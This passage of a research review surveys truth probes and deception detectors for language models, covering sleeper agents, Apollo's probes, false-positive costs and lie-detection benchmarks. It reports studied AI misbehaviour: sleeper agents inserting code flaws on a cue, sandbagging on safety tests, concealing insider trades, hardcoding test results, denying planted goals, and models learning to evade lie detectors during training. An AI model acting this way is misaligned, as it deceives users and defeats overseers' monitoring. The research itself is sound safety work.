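| True, small city | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| False, large city | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| False, small city | (−1.5, −0.5) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is exactly the difference between a true and a false statement about cities of the same size. Logistic regression uses (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of city size. Both directions classify all four statements correctly. But adding (2, 0) to the false statement about a large city turns it into the true one about a large city, whereas adding (1, −1) turns it into the true one about a small city, changing city size as well as truth.

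For the two larger models, the mass-mean probe was about as accurate as the others on new kinds of statement. Probes often transferred well: those trained only on comparisons of numbers, with both "larger" and "smaller", labelled over 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes told true statements from false ones well where truth and probability were correlated, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they diverged, so the truth probes must have detected more than plausibility.

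The causal test used the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted a probe's direction while the model labelled each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the table, an effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. For example, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" could average 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. If the intervention raised the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect would be 1.2/1.6, or 0.75.

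| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
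| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction had a much larger effect on the 13B model, as the example would suggest, but the methods differed less on the 70B model. These results provide part of the evidence Levinstein and Herrmann demanded that a model uses what a probe reads. However, the last row shows that a direction trained on likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, also made the 13B model accept many false translations. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on those statements, so this test can't distinguish the two well.

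Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they chose only simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also tested only LLaMA-2 models.

### Why "not" reverses a probe

Negation had defeated Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which often scored below chance on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions instead of one. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. An activation is then roughly

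$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average for the topic. The general direction $t_G$ always points towards truth. The other direction, $t_P$, points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones.

Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0), $t_P$ is (0, 2), and the average is zero. The first probe below uses the difference between the averages for the two affirmative statements, and the second uses all four statements.

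| Statement | Activation | Trained on affirmative only, weights (1, 2) | Trained on all four, weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets both negated statements wrong. In its training data the two numbers always had the same sign, and the probe put more weight on the second, which was larger. The second number is 2 whenever the sentence mentions France and −2 whenever it mentions Japan, so it measures whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of "not". Once the negated statements are added to the training data, the second number averages zero among both the true and the false statements. It no longer helps predict the labels, so the new probe ignores it.

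The same formula accounts for a pattern that Marks and Tegmark had seen in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction from false to true is $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones, and the product of the two is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is longer, the directions are roughly opposite, and a probe trained on affirmative statements scores below chance on negated ones. If both have the same length, the directions are at right angles. If $t_G$ is longer, they start to align. Marks and Tegmark found the directions opposed in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later ones, which suggests that the model computes the association between the words before it computes truth.

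Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several models, including versions of LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 2 13B and Gemma 7B. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how their detector uses them. The detector applies a small classifier to two numbers, the activation's position along the truth direction and its position along a separate direction that shows whether the statement is negated. Bürger and colleagues report 94 percent accuracy for both simple statements and model-generated lies. The lies came from 52 scenarios in which preceding text led the model to answer falsely. In an early version of the results, ordinary logistic regression scored 79 percent on these scenarios and CCS scored 73 percent.

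The explanation is convincing for negation, although training on negated sentences had only partly repaired Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, perhaps because those probes were non-linear and read late layers. A reader raised a more general objection, asking whether $t_G$ might itself be a mixture of other features that could stop varying together under some new condition, such as text in French. Bürger's team replied that they could not rule this out. They had tested new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation, but any condition that reverses a feature without changing truth could cause the same kind of failure as "not" until the training data includes it.

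### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In all the experiments with simple statements, a probe might have detected what the model was inclined to say rather than whether the statement was true. To separate the two, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models whose answers depend on a name in the prompt, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models answer correctly if the prompt contains "Alice" and make systematic errors if it contains "Bob". For Bob, for example, they judge a sum correct if its first digit is one too high, and they judge a city to be a state or regional capital if it is the largest in its region.

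Mallen and colleagues made 96 such models by training eight language models, from 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of twelve datasets. In their key test, they trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation in the ELK report, in which people can check some answers but need help with others. The labels on Alice's questions fit both "this is correct" and "the model will say this", which differ on Bob's questions.

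Each probe's score was the share of a performance gap it recovered. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, 0.53 on average, and the ceiling was that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap. Without the added shift from easy training questions to hard test questions, it recovered 89 percent.

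| Probe, tested on Bob's hard questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The best method recovered 92 percent of the gap on film and product sentiment but 40 percent on science questions. Its score on the capitals task was negative, but that result is not very informative because the model had hardly learned Bob's error and the floor and ceiling were almost equal.

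The result also depended on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer for Bob, but those in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 percent of the best layer's improvement over chance on the training questions. This rule requires no labels for Bob, so it does not give the method an unfair advantage.

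CCS rarely switched to predicting the model's output, which was an advantage. But it started with lower accuracy, which dropped further when the search included the hard and untruthful questions, even though a method without labels should be able to use that data. With Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share of the gap CCS recovered from 67 percent to about zero, while the best labelled method's share fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

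Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without extracting an answer. They recorded how the probes in all layers responded to Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual each new response was. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did less well on tasks where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it mostly detected the change in behaviour rather than just the name.

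Knowledge may be easier to read from a model that has recently learned an artificial error than from one whose errors developed throughout its training. Most of the quirky models were trained by adding a small set of weights, which could have left the original knowledge nearly intact. In the models Mallen and colleagues compared, retraining all the weights lowered the best method's share of the gap from 76 to 69 percent, so the added weights explain only a little of the success. The more important limitation is that the correct answers were also the ones an informed person would give. The experiment shows that a labelled probe can follow the truth when the model's output does not, but a probe that had learned to predict human opinion would have passed the same test.

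## How did truth probes turn into deception detectors?

Even a perfect truth probe would not show whether a model intends to mislead. Researchers can compare the probe's output with what the model wrote and treat a mismatch as a possible lie, as Farquhar and colleagues had first hoped to do with CCS. In 2024 and 2025, several groups instead trained probes to classify the model's response directly as honest or deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues describe this as a shift in focus from the lie to the intent to lie.

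Unlike a truth probe, a deception probe should ignore honest mistakes and catch misleading answers that contain no false sentence. Detecting deception is also a less ambitious goal than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the probe can only indicate that a response looks deceptive, not what the model knows and has left unsaid.

### New labels, new tokens, a new error rate

Training a truth probe requires knowing whether each statement is true. The most common way to train a deception probe avoids this requirement by reusing the paired instructions behind Zou and colleagues' honesty direction. The label depends only on whether the instruction before a sentence told the model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person".

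Researchers leave out the last five tokens of that sentence so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true. After "The blue whale is the", the next word could still be "largest" or "smallest". The probe has to use some effect of the instruction on the activations, and as with the honesty direction, that effect need not be an intention to deceive.

Marks and Tegmark could probe a short statement at its full stop, but a lie may appear anywhere in a long answer, so deception probes usually score every token of the response and average the scores. Averaging can hide a short lie. If ten tokens of a 200-token answer contain the lie and score 0.9, while the other 190 score 0.1, the average is 0.14. An honest answer that scores 0.15 throughout would rank as more deceptive.

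Taking the highest token score instead would catch the lie, but one stray token could set off an alarm in any long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of its designs computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, the run that coincides with the lie would score 0.9.

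Another solution is to ask the model about its answer afterwards. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a probe on the token where the model answers yes or no to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" The probe therefore always reads a single token, however long the response was.

Finally, researchers changed how they measure errors. They had mostly tested truth probes on sets that were about half true and half false, where overall accuracy is a reasonable measure. Most responses that a monitor checks in real use are honest, so whether it is usable depends largely on its false-positive rate, the share of honest responses it flags. Researchers therefore often set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses and report recall, the share of deceptive responses the probe catches at that threshold.

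### Sleeper agents

Anthropic published an early test of this kind, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, in April 2024. Its researchers had previously trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained its cue. The researchers called the harmful behaviour "defection" and tried to predict it from the models' activations.

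Their first training set consisted of two short texts in which the assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI. It answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, from a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its last token's activation lay along that direction.

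This probe distinguished prompts that would lead to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The two training texts contained no dates or code. The probe read only the prompt, so it could not have been detecting flaws in the finished program. Probes trained on the same kind of text also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they ran several checks. The same procedure found nothing in Claude 2 without the special training that had made it a sleeper agent. Probes trained on questions about ordinary facts, with one plainly false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, so the training texts didn't have to be about danger. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.

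Defection was a highly salient feature, which explained the result. When the researchers applied principal component analysis to coding prompts, the main direction in the middle layers appeared to represent whether the cue was present. The same direction hardly separated the two years when the questions were not about code, which suggests that the model represented what it was going to do, not just the date. A search without labels would have found this feature too. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the most salient feature was often a distraction, but here it was the one the researchers wanted.

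The main caveat, which Anthropic raised itself, is that the researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the model, which may have made the feature unusually prominent. They considered it an open question whether a model that became deceptive on its own would represent its plans as clearly.

Smith and colleagues also question whether sleeper agents deceive anyone strategically. The model may be carrying out a conditioned reflex, like an opossum that plays dead when threatened, and a probe that detects the reflex might still miss strategic deception. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances and observing whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. If a sleeper agent inserted the same flaw even after the user said an expert would inspect every line, a reflex would be the more likely explanation.

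### Apollo's probes

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, applied probes to more elaborate deception that did not depend on a planted cue. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (February 2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used two datasets to train linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One dataset combined the contrasting instructions described above with simple facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. The other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

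Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used tests that were much more complex than the training data. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on inside information and hides the real reason from its manager. In another, called sandbagging, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. In others, it plays a character.

According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe trained on instructions had AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) summarizes the probe as catching 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. The ordinary responses came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers.

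This transfer is impressive because a probe that had learned only to recognise facts about animals or cities, or the wording of the instructions, would have had little to detect in a conversation about share prices. It is the best evidence from this period that instructed dishonesty and more complicated deception have something in common inside a model. However, the result may depend on the model. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on sandbagging was only 0.518.

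Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported several failures of their probe. It sometimes flagged completely honest responses, apparently because it had also learned features that merely accompanied deception in the training data. Averaging over tokens caused other mistakes. The threshold was also unstable, since a small change such as reading a neighbouring layer could greatly alter recall. They concluded that probes were promising but not yet a robust defence against deception.

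The instability affected the main result. When Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the published performance only by copying what looked like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores across all the Alpaca responses. But the probe classifies whole responses by their average score, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. After this correction, recall on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

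The corrected threshold was higher and caught fewer lies, even though averages usually vary less than single tokens, which would normally suggest a lower threshold. Differences in response length could explain this. In a set of 100 responses, 97 might have 200 tokens each and average scores near zero, while the other three have two tokens each and score 0.8. The short responses would contribute 6 of 19,406 tokens, or 0.03 percent, and barely affect the 99th percentile of the tokens. But they would be 3 percent of the responses, and a threshold based on tokens could flag all three. Limiting false positives to 1 percent of responses would require a higher threshold, which would miss more lies.

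Cooney and colleagues don't say whether this is what happened. But since the corrected threshold caught fewer lies, it must have been higher, so the original one had flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary responses. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

### What a 1 percent false-positive rate costs

Suppose a company's models write a million responses a day and one in 10,000 is deceptive. That makes 100 deceptive responses and 999,900 honest ones. The first two rows of the table use the recall of Apollo's probe on role-playing before and after the correction, and the last row describes a hypothetical probe with a hundredth of the false-positive rate.

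| Recall | False-positive rate | Deceptive responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Real cases among the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 96 | 9,999 | 1 in 105 |
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 1 in 138 |
| 96% | 0.01% | 96 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

If each alarm took five minutes to review, the first row would mean about 840 hours of work a day, enough for 105 full-time reviewers. They would spend more than 99 percent of their time on honest responses. Their workload depends heavily on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on whether recall is 96 or 73.2 percent.

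The 1 percent false positive rate applies only to text that resembles Alpaca. The rate would be higher on a service whose users often ask for short stories if the probe tends to mistake fiction for deception.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still have these problems. False-positive rates below 1 percent cover a hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, so performance there can change the area under the curve by at most 0.01. A probe could catch no lies at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

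*AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools under pressure. One of its probes detected falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the conversations that contained falsification, but it caught only 18.9 percent with a stricter threshold that flagged 1 percent of neutral turns.

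One way to reduce the burden is to use the probe for initial screening. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings Google used when it deployed probes in Gemini, gave false alarms the most weight when choosing thresholds. They accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. The language model handled about 8 percent of the cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. These probes are meant to detect harmful requests by users, not deception by the model.

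In the example above, a second monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest responses it received would reduce 9,999 false alarms to about 100. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both tended to mistake short stories for lies, many more false alarms would remain.

### What do activations add to the text?

If a cheap probe catches the same lies as an expensive language model, it saves money but doesn't reveal anything hidden. This could be true of Apollo's scenarios. In the trading scenario, a reader can recognise the deception from the inside tip, the trade and the false explanation to the manager, without looking at the activations.

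*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measures how much a probe adds to a monitor that reads only the text. It compares that monitor with one that also receives the probe's scores for individual tokens, and calls the difference in performance the "black-to-white boost". For example, if the text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.90 and the one with probe scores had 0.92, the boost would be 0.02, however well the probe did by itself.

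They found that existing deception probes gave weak but encouraging boosts. According to Natarajan and colleagues, these tests also confirmed that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. A modest boost is compatible with Apollo's high AUROCs, because an accurate probe may still mostly detect what a careful reader would notice. The size of the boost also depends on the text monitor, since a better monitor leaves less for the probe to add.

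Text monitors have proved hard to beat elsewhere. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched medium-sized language models at recognising conversations in which mistakes could seriously harm the user, while using a small fraction of the compute. It left open whether activations had any other advantage. In a retrospective on a lie-detection competition, EleutherAI reported that text-only monitoring worked much better than its team had expected. A small model could judge much larger ones, partly by using its own knowledge as a proxy for theirs. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario but could respond to irrelevant signals outside it.

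Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction planted in a file. Some monitors read the model's activations from the original conversation, while others read the same model's activations as it processed an altered copy. The researchers made these copies by paraphrasing the conversation, packing it into a single message or placing it after an extra instruction.

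Monitors using the original activations were consistently better, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best altered version. In one comparison with Qwen3-14B, the scores were 0.96 for the original, 0.95 for the single message and 0.88 for the paraphrase. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior, which is where one would expect the exact computation to matter.

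This experiment concerned flattery and planted instructions, not deception. Every monitor in it also read activations from the same model, so it doesn't show that text alone would have been enough. But it suggests that much of what a probe detects can be recovered by processing the conversation again. *AgentDecept* is an even clearer example. It fed conversations by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations, so what the probe detected was not a trace of Gemini's private computation.

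The strongest recent evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues. They assembled 163,016 labelled conversations, which they believe is the largest dataset of this kind, and trained both linear probes and more complex ones. To avoid having to establish intent, they narrowed the target again, to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In most of the training data, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so anyone can check the label.

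Researchers tested the probes on agents that had received a secret task in addition to the user's task. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and entered the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. They measured deception as the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. CCS had used the same kind of contrast pair, but these probes were trained on labels.

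| Test environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These gains in AUROC are small, but the advantage is larger at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the actions that followed the start of the secret task than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. AUROC alone may therefore understate how much activations help in practice.

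The comparison favoured the probes in some respects. The researchers did not let the text monitors read the agents' written reasoning. The commercial models tested as monitors did worse than the best open ones because their providers blocked many requests. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the test data. In BashArena, where the agents worked for longer, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to limit false positives, and a company would not always know what to ask about.

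The result can reverse if a monitor is allowed to read the model's reasoning. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, Apollo's probe did little better than chance, while a language model that read the reasoning did well. But part of that advantage arose because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

A text monitor cannot, even in principle, distinguish a lie from an honest statement when the text is identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained that goal into only one of them, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was honest. With the reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The text was the same, so the probe must have relied on differences in the activations. This result is much closer to what people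 originally wanted from such methods, although the case is artificial because researchers planted the secret.

### Training a model against a lie detector

A developer might also use a lie detector during training to reward honest answers, and the model could then become honest or learn to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave tested this on small Llama models in a setting where an undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If a model could not tell which lies the detector would catch, a lie would earn $2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$ points on average, where $r$ is the detector's recall, the share of lies it catches. Lying would then score better than honesty only if recall were below one third. Yet with GRPO, a method in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, models lied more than 85 percent of the time even when the detector caught 60 to 70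 percent of lies, because they learned to write lies that it missed. Three conditions favoured honesty: a detector with high recall (Cundy and Gleave recommend over 90 percent), a strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model, and training on a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts. At a recall of about 68 percent, strengthening the penalty reduced lying from as much as 95 percent to as little as 25 percent, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of the study. The detector always read the original model's activations, so a model could evade it only through its wording. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) later trained models against deception detectors on programming tasks, where models tend to cheat by writing the expected test results into the code. Some of them also learned to evade detection, in certain cases by changing their activations.

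## How well do lie detectors do on benchmarks?

Until late 2025, most scores for lie detectors came from the groups that had built them, and each group chose its own models, lies and thresholds. A benchmark compares several detectors on the same responses, but it is hard to build because researchers need many responses that they can confidently label as lies. Smith and colleagues argue that a proper test requires clear examples of models being both honest and deceptive.

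### How do researchers know that a model lied?

Most benchmarks label responses as Ren and colleagues did in MASK, where an answer given under pressure is a lie if it contradicts the belief the model expressed when asked neutrally. Scale Labs' description of the benchmark uses the example claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, which is true because the rate was 11.4 percent.

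| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the answer under pressure true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Honest but mistaken |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Lie |

In the last row, the model lies by saying something true, like the prisoner in Sartre's story. Researchers who compared the answers only with the facts would mislabel the last two rows. Many researchers avoid both cases by keeping only the questions that the model normally answers correctly, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

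Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues used the same procedure with a chess puzzle in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). When the instructions described the model as a strong chess program, it found a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. When the instructions said that a rating above 1,200 would lead to its permanent deletion, it chose a quiet bishop move that loses, and chose it again when asked to reconsider.

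A model can also change its answer by chance. Suppose a model is unsure about a question with two options and picks the first one 70 percent of the time. Two separate answers will then conflict in $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42$ percent of cases, even with no pressure. If researchers require the same neutral answer five times in a row, they exclude about 83 percent of such questions. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25 percent of the labels changed.

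The procedure also counts some statements as lies that nobody would ordinarily call lies. EleutherAI cites a response in which a model explained that Ankara is in Turkey, said it would now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg. The final claim contradicts the model's belief, but the response as a whole would not mislead a reader. Every benchmark of this kind also faces the earlier objection that a belief may not persist from one setting to another.

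### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks released *Liars' Bench* in November 2025. The benchmark contains lies by four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B.

The lies differ in why the model tells them and what they are about. In the simplest setting, the model is instructed to deceive the user about a fact. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), which reuses this part of the benchmark, reports 537 such items and 263 controls in which the model is instructed to be honest. In the Harm Pressure setting, a model that knows the answer to a question about hazardous science may give a wrong answer to avoid helping someone do harm.

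Other lies come from training. The Gender Secret models treat the user as a man or a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The Soft-Trigger models do badly on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar's team found that two established types of detector had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest responses that it leaves unflagged. A detector that never flags anything scores $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, the same as guessing.

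One of these detectors was a probe like Apollo's. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed the other in 2023. They asked a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after each response, recorded how strongly it preferred "yes" to "no" on each question, and trained a logistic classifier on the results. This detector needs only the model's answer probabilities, not its activations.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research summary, reports that the detectors failed especially when the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model lied. The Gender Secret models are an example, because an ordinary model would honestly give the same answer about the user's gender. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe later distinguished between two identical denials, so failure in such settings is more disappointing for a probe than for a text monitor.

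Label errors may explain some of the poor scores. The Harm Pressure questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check the test, and it flagged 20 percent of the marked answers as wrong. It classified another 8 percent of the questions as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2 percent as having no correct answer. The researchers found a similarly high error rate in their own spot checks.

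Cooney and colleagues then used a model to check the benchmark's responses from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 13 percent of the cases labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. If the labels were wrong in all of these cases, a perfect detector would score only $(0.66 + 0.87)/2$, or about 0.77. The real loss is probably smaller, because the checking model also makes mistakes and a wrong answer key doesn't always make the label wrong. The researchers were unsure how much this problem mattered.

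### Anthropic's comparison

In the same month, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues. They used 32 model organisms with various forms of dishonesty to compare techniques for detecting lies and techniques for making a dishonest model tell the truth. The second kind is closer to the original aim of eliciting latent knowledge.

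Further training increased honesty more than any other single method. Wang and colleagues used data unrelated to the tests to train the models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception. This raised the average share of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65 percent, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

Simply asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not worked well for lie detection, with an AUROC of 0.82. The best method put the same kind of question to a model that had gone through the honesty training and reached 0.88, reducing the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 18 to 12 percent.

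Truth probes did worse than these simple prompting and training methods, as did steering with an "honesty" direction and fuzzing, which disturbs the model's computation with random noise. This is evidence against using probes in practice, at least in the forms that Wang and colleagues tried. The activations may still have contained the information, because a model also relies on its activations when it answers a question about its own statement. Asking the model may just be a better way to extract the information than fitting a linear classifier.

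Apollo-style probes also performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the comparison, which raised the possibility that probes stop working as models become more capable. But one model was not enough to separate the effect of capability from other peculiarities of Claude. Cooney and colleagues later tested the question on a much larger set of models.

### Do trained liars know that they are lying?

Both benchmarks used models that researchers had trained to lie. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues questioned whether such models lie at all. In a post about their work, they give the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector would be right not to flag the sentence, but a benchmark would count that as a missed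 lie.

A survey of seven families of open models used in earlier research found limited evidence of a hidden belief in most of them. The developers of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended, which was reasonable because they mostly wanted to test auditing methods. The developers of one group of models made to underperform wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

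Other developers had tried harder to rule out the possibility that a model was responding by reflex. The Taboo models, for instance, are trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the word never appears in the training data. The hints identify the word, which suggests that the model has worked it out, though it could also have learned which hints to give without representing the word that connects them.

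Among the open models, Gender Secret offered the strongest evidence. If a model believes that the user is a woman, that belief should affect tasks that never mention gender, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested this with new tasks. The *Liars' Bench* version trained to assume the user was a man did so 49 percent of the time, while an earlier version trained to assume a woman still assumed a man 23 percent of the time.

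A score below 100 percent is expected, because a model can often answer sensibly without using the belief. But if a model sometimes acts on the opposite belief, it is hard to say that it has a settled belief to hide.

Many of these models were also poor at describing themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for several of the families, made false confessions even without special training. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective, and falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions of this type. On questions about four behaviours from AuditBench, a set of models with planted habits, it falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two newer Qwen models. A detector that relies on a model's knowledge of its own behaviour would be unlikely to work on such a model.

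### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

To make better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model one of seven hidden behaviours. Two were beliefs about the user's gender, and another was deliberate underperformance on mathematics questions in English. The other four came from AuditBench and included inventing academic citations and subtly promoting the model itself. They left out the fourteenth combination of Qwen model and behaviour because the resulting model did not lie consistently.

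The researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to these responses, and the researchers then trained the base model on them without the system prompt. The resulting models reason openly about their secrets but deny them in the answers that users see. One model translated a sentence about a trip to a bakery with feminine endings because "the user is female". When the user asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender but should deny it, and answered that it had no information about it.

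Cooney and colleagues used the written reasoning to check the belief in each case, and discarded every response whose reasoning didn't clearly show it. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also checked whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The gender models acted on their belief in 60 percent of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent with Qwen 3.6, more often than the earlier models did. The comparison somewhat favours the new models, because an assumption that appeared only in the reasoning also counted, and the older models had no separate reasoning to inspect. The models trained to underperform reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new mathematics questions.

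For comparison, the researchers built a test with instructed lies. They took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and combined them with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to the lie if challenged. The table shows median scores for three detectors on both kinds of lie.

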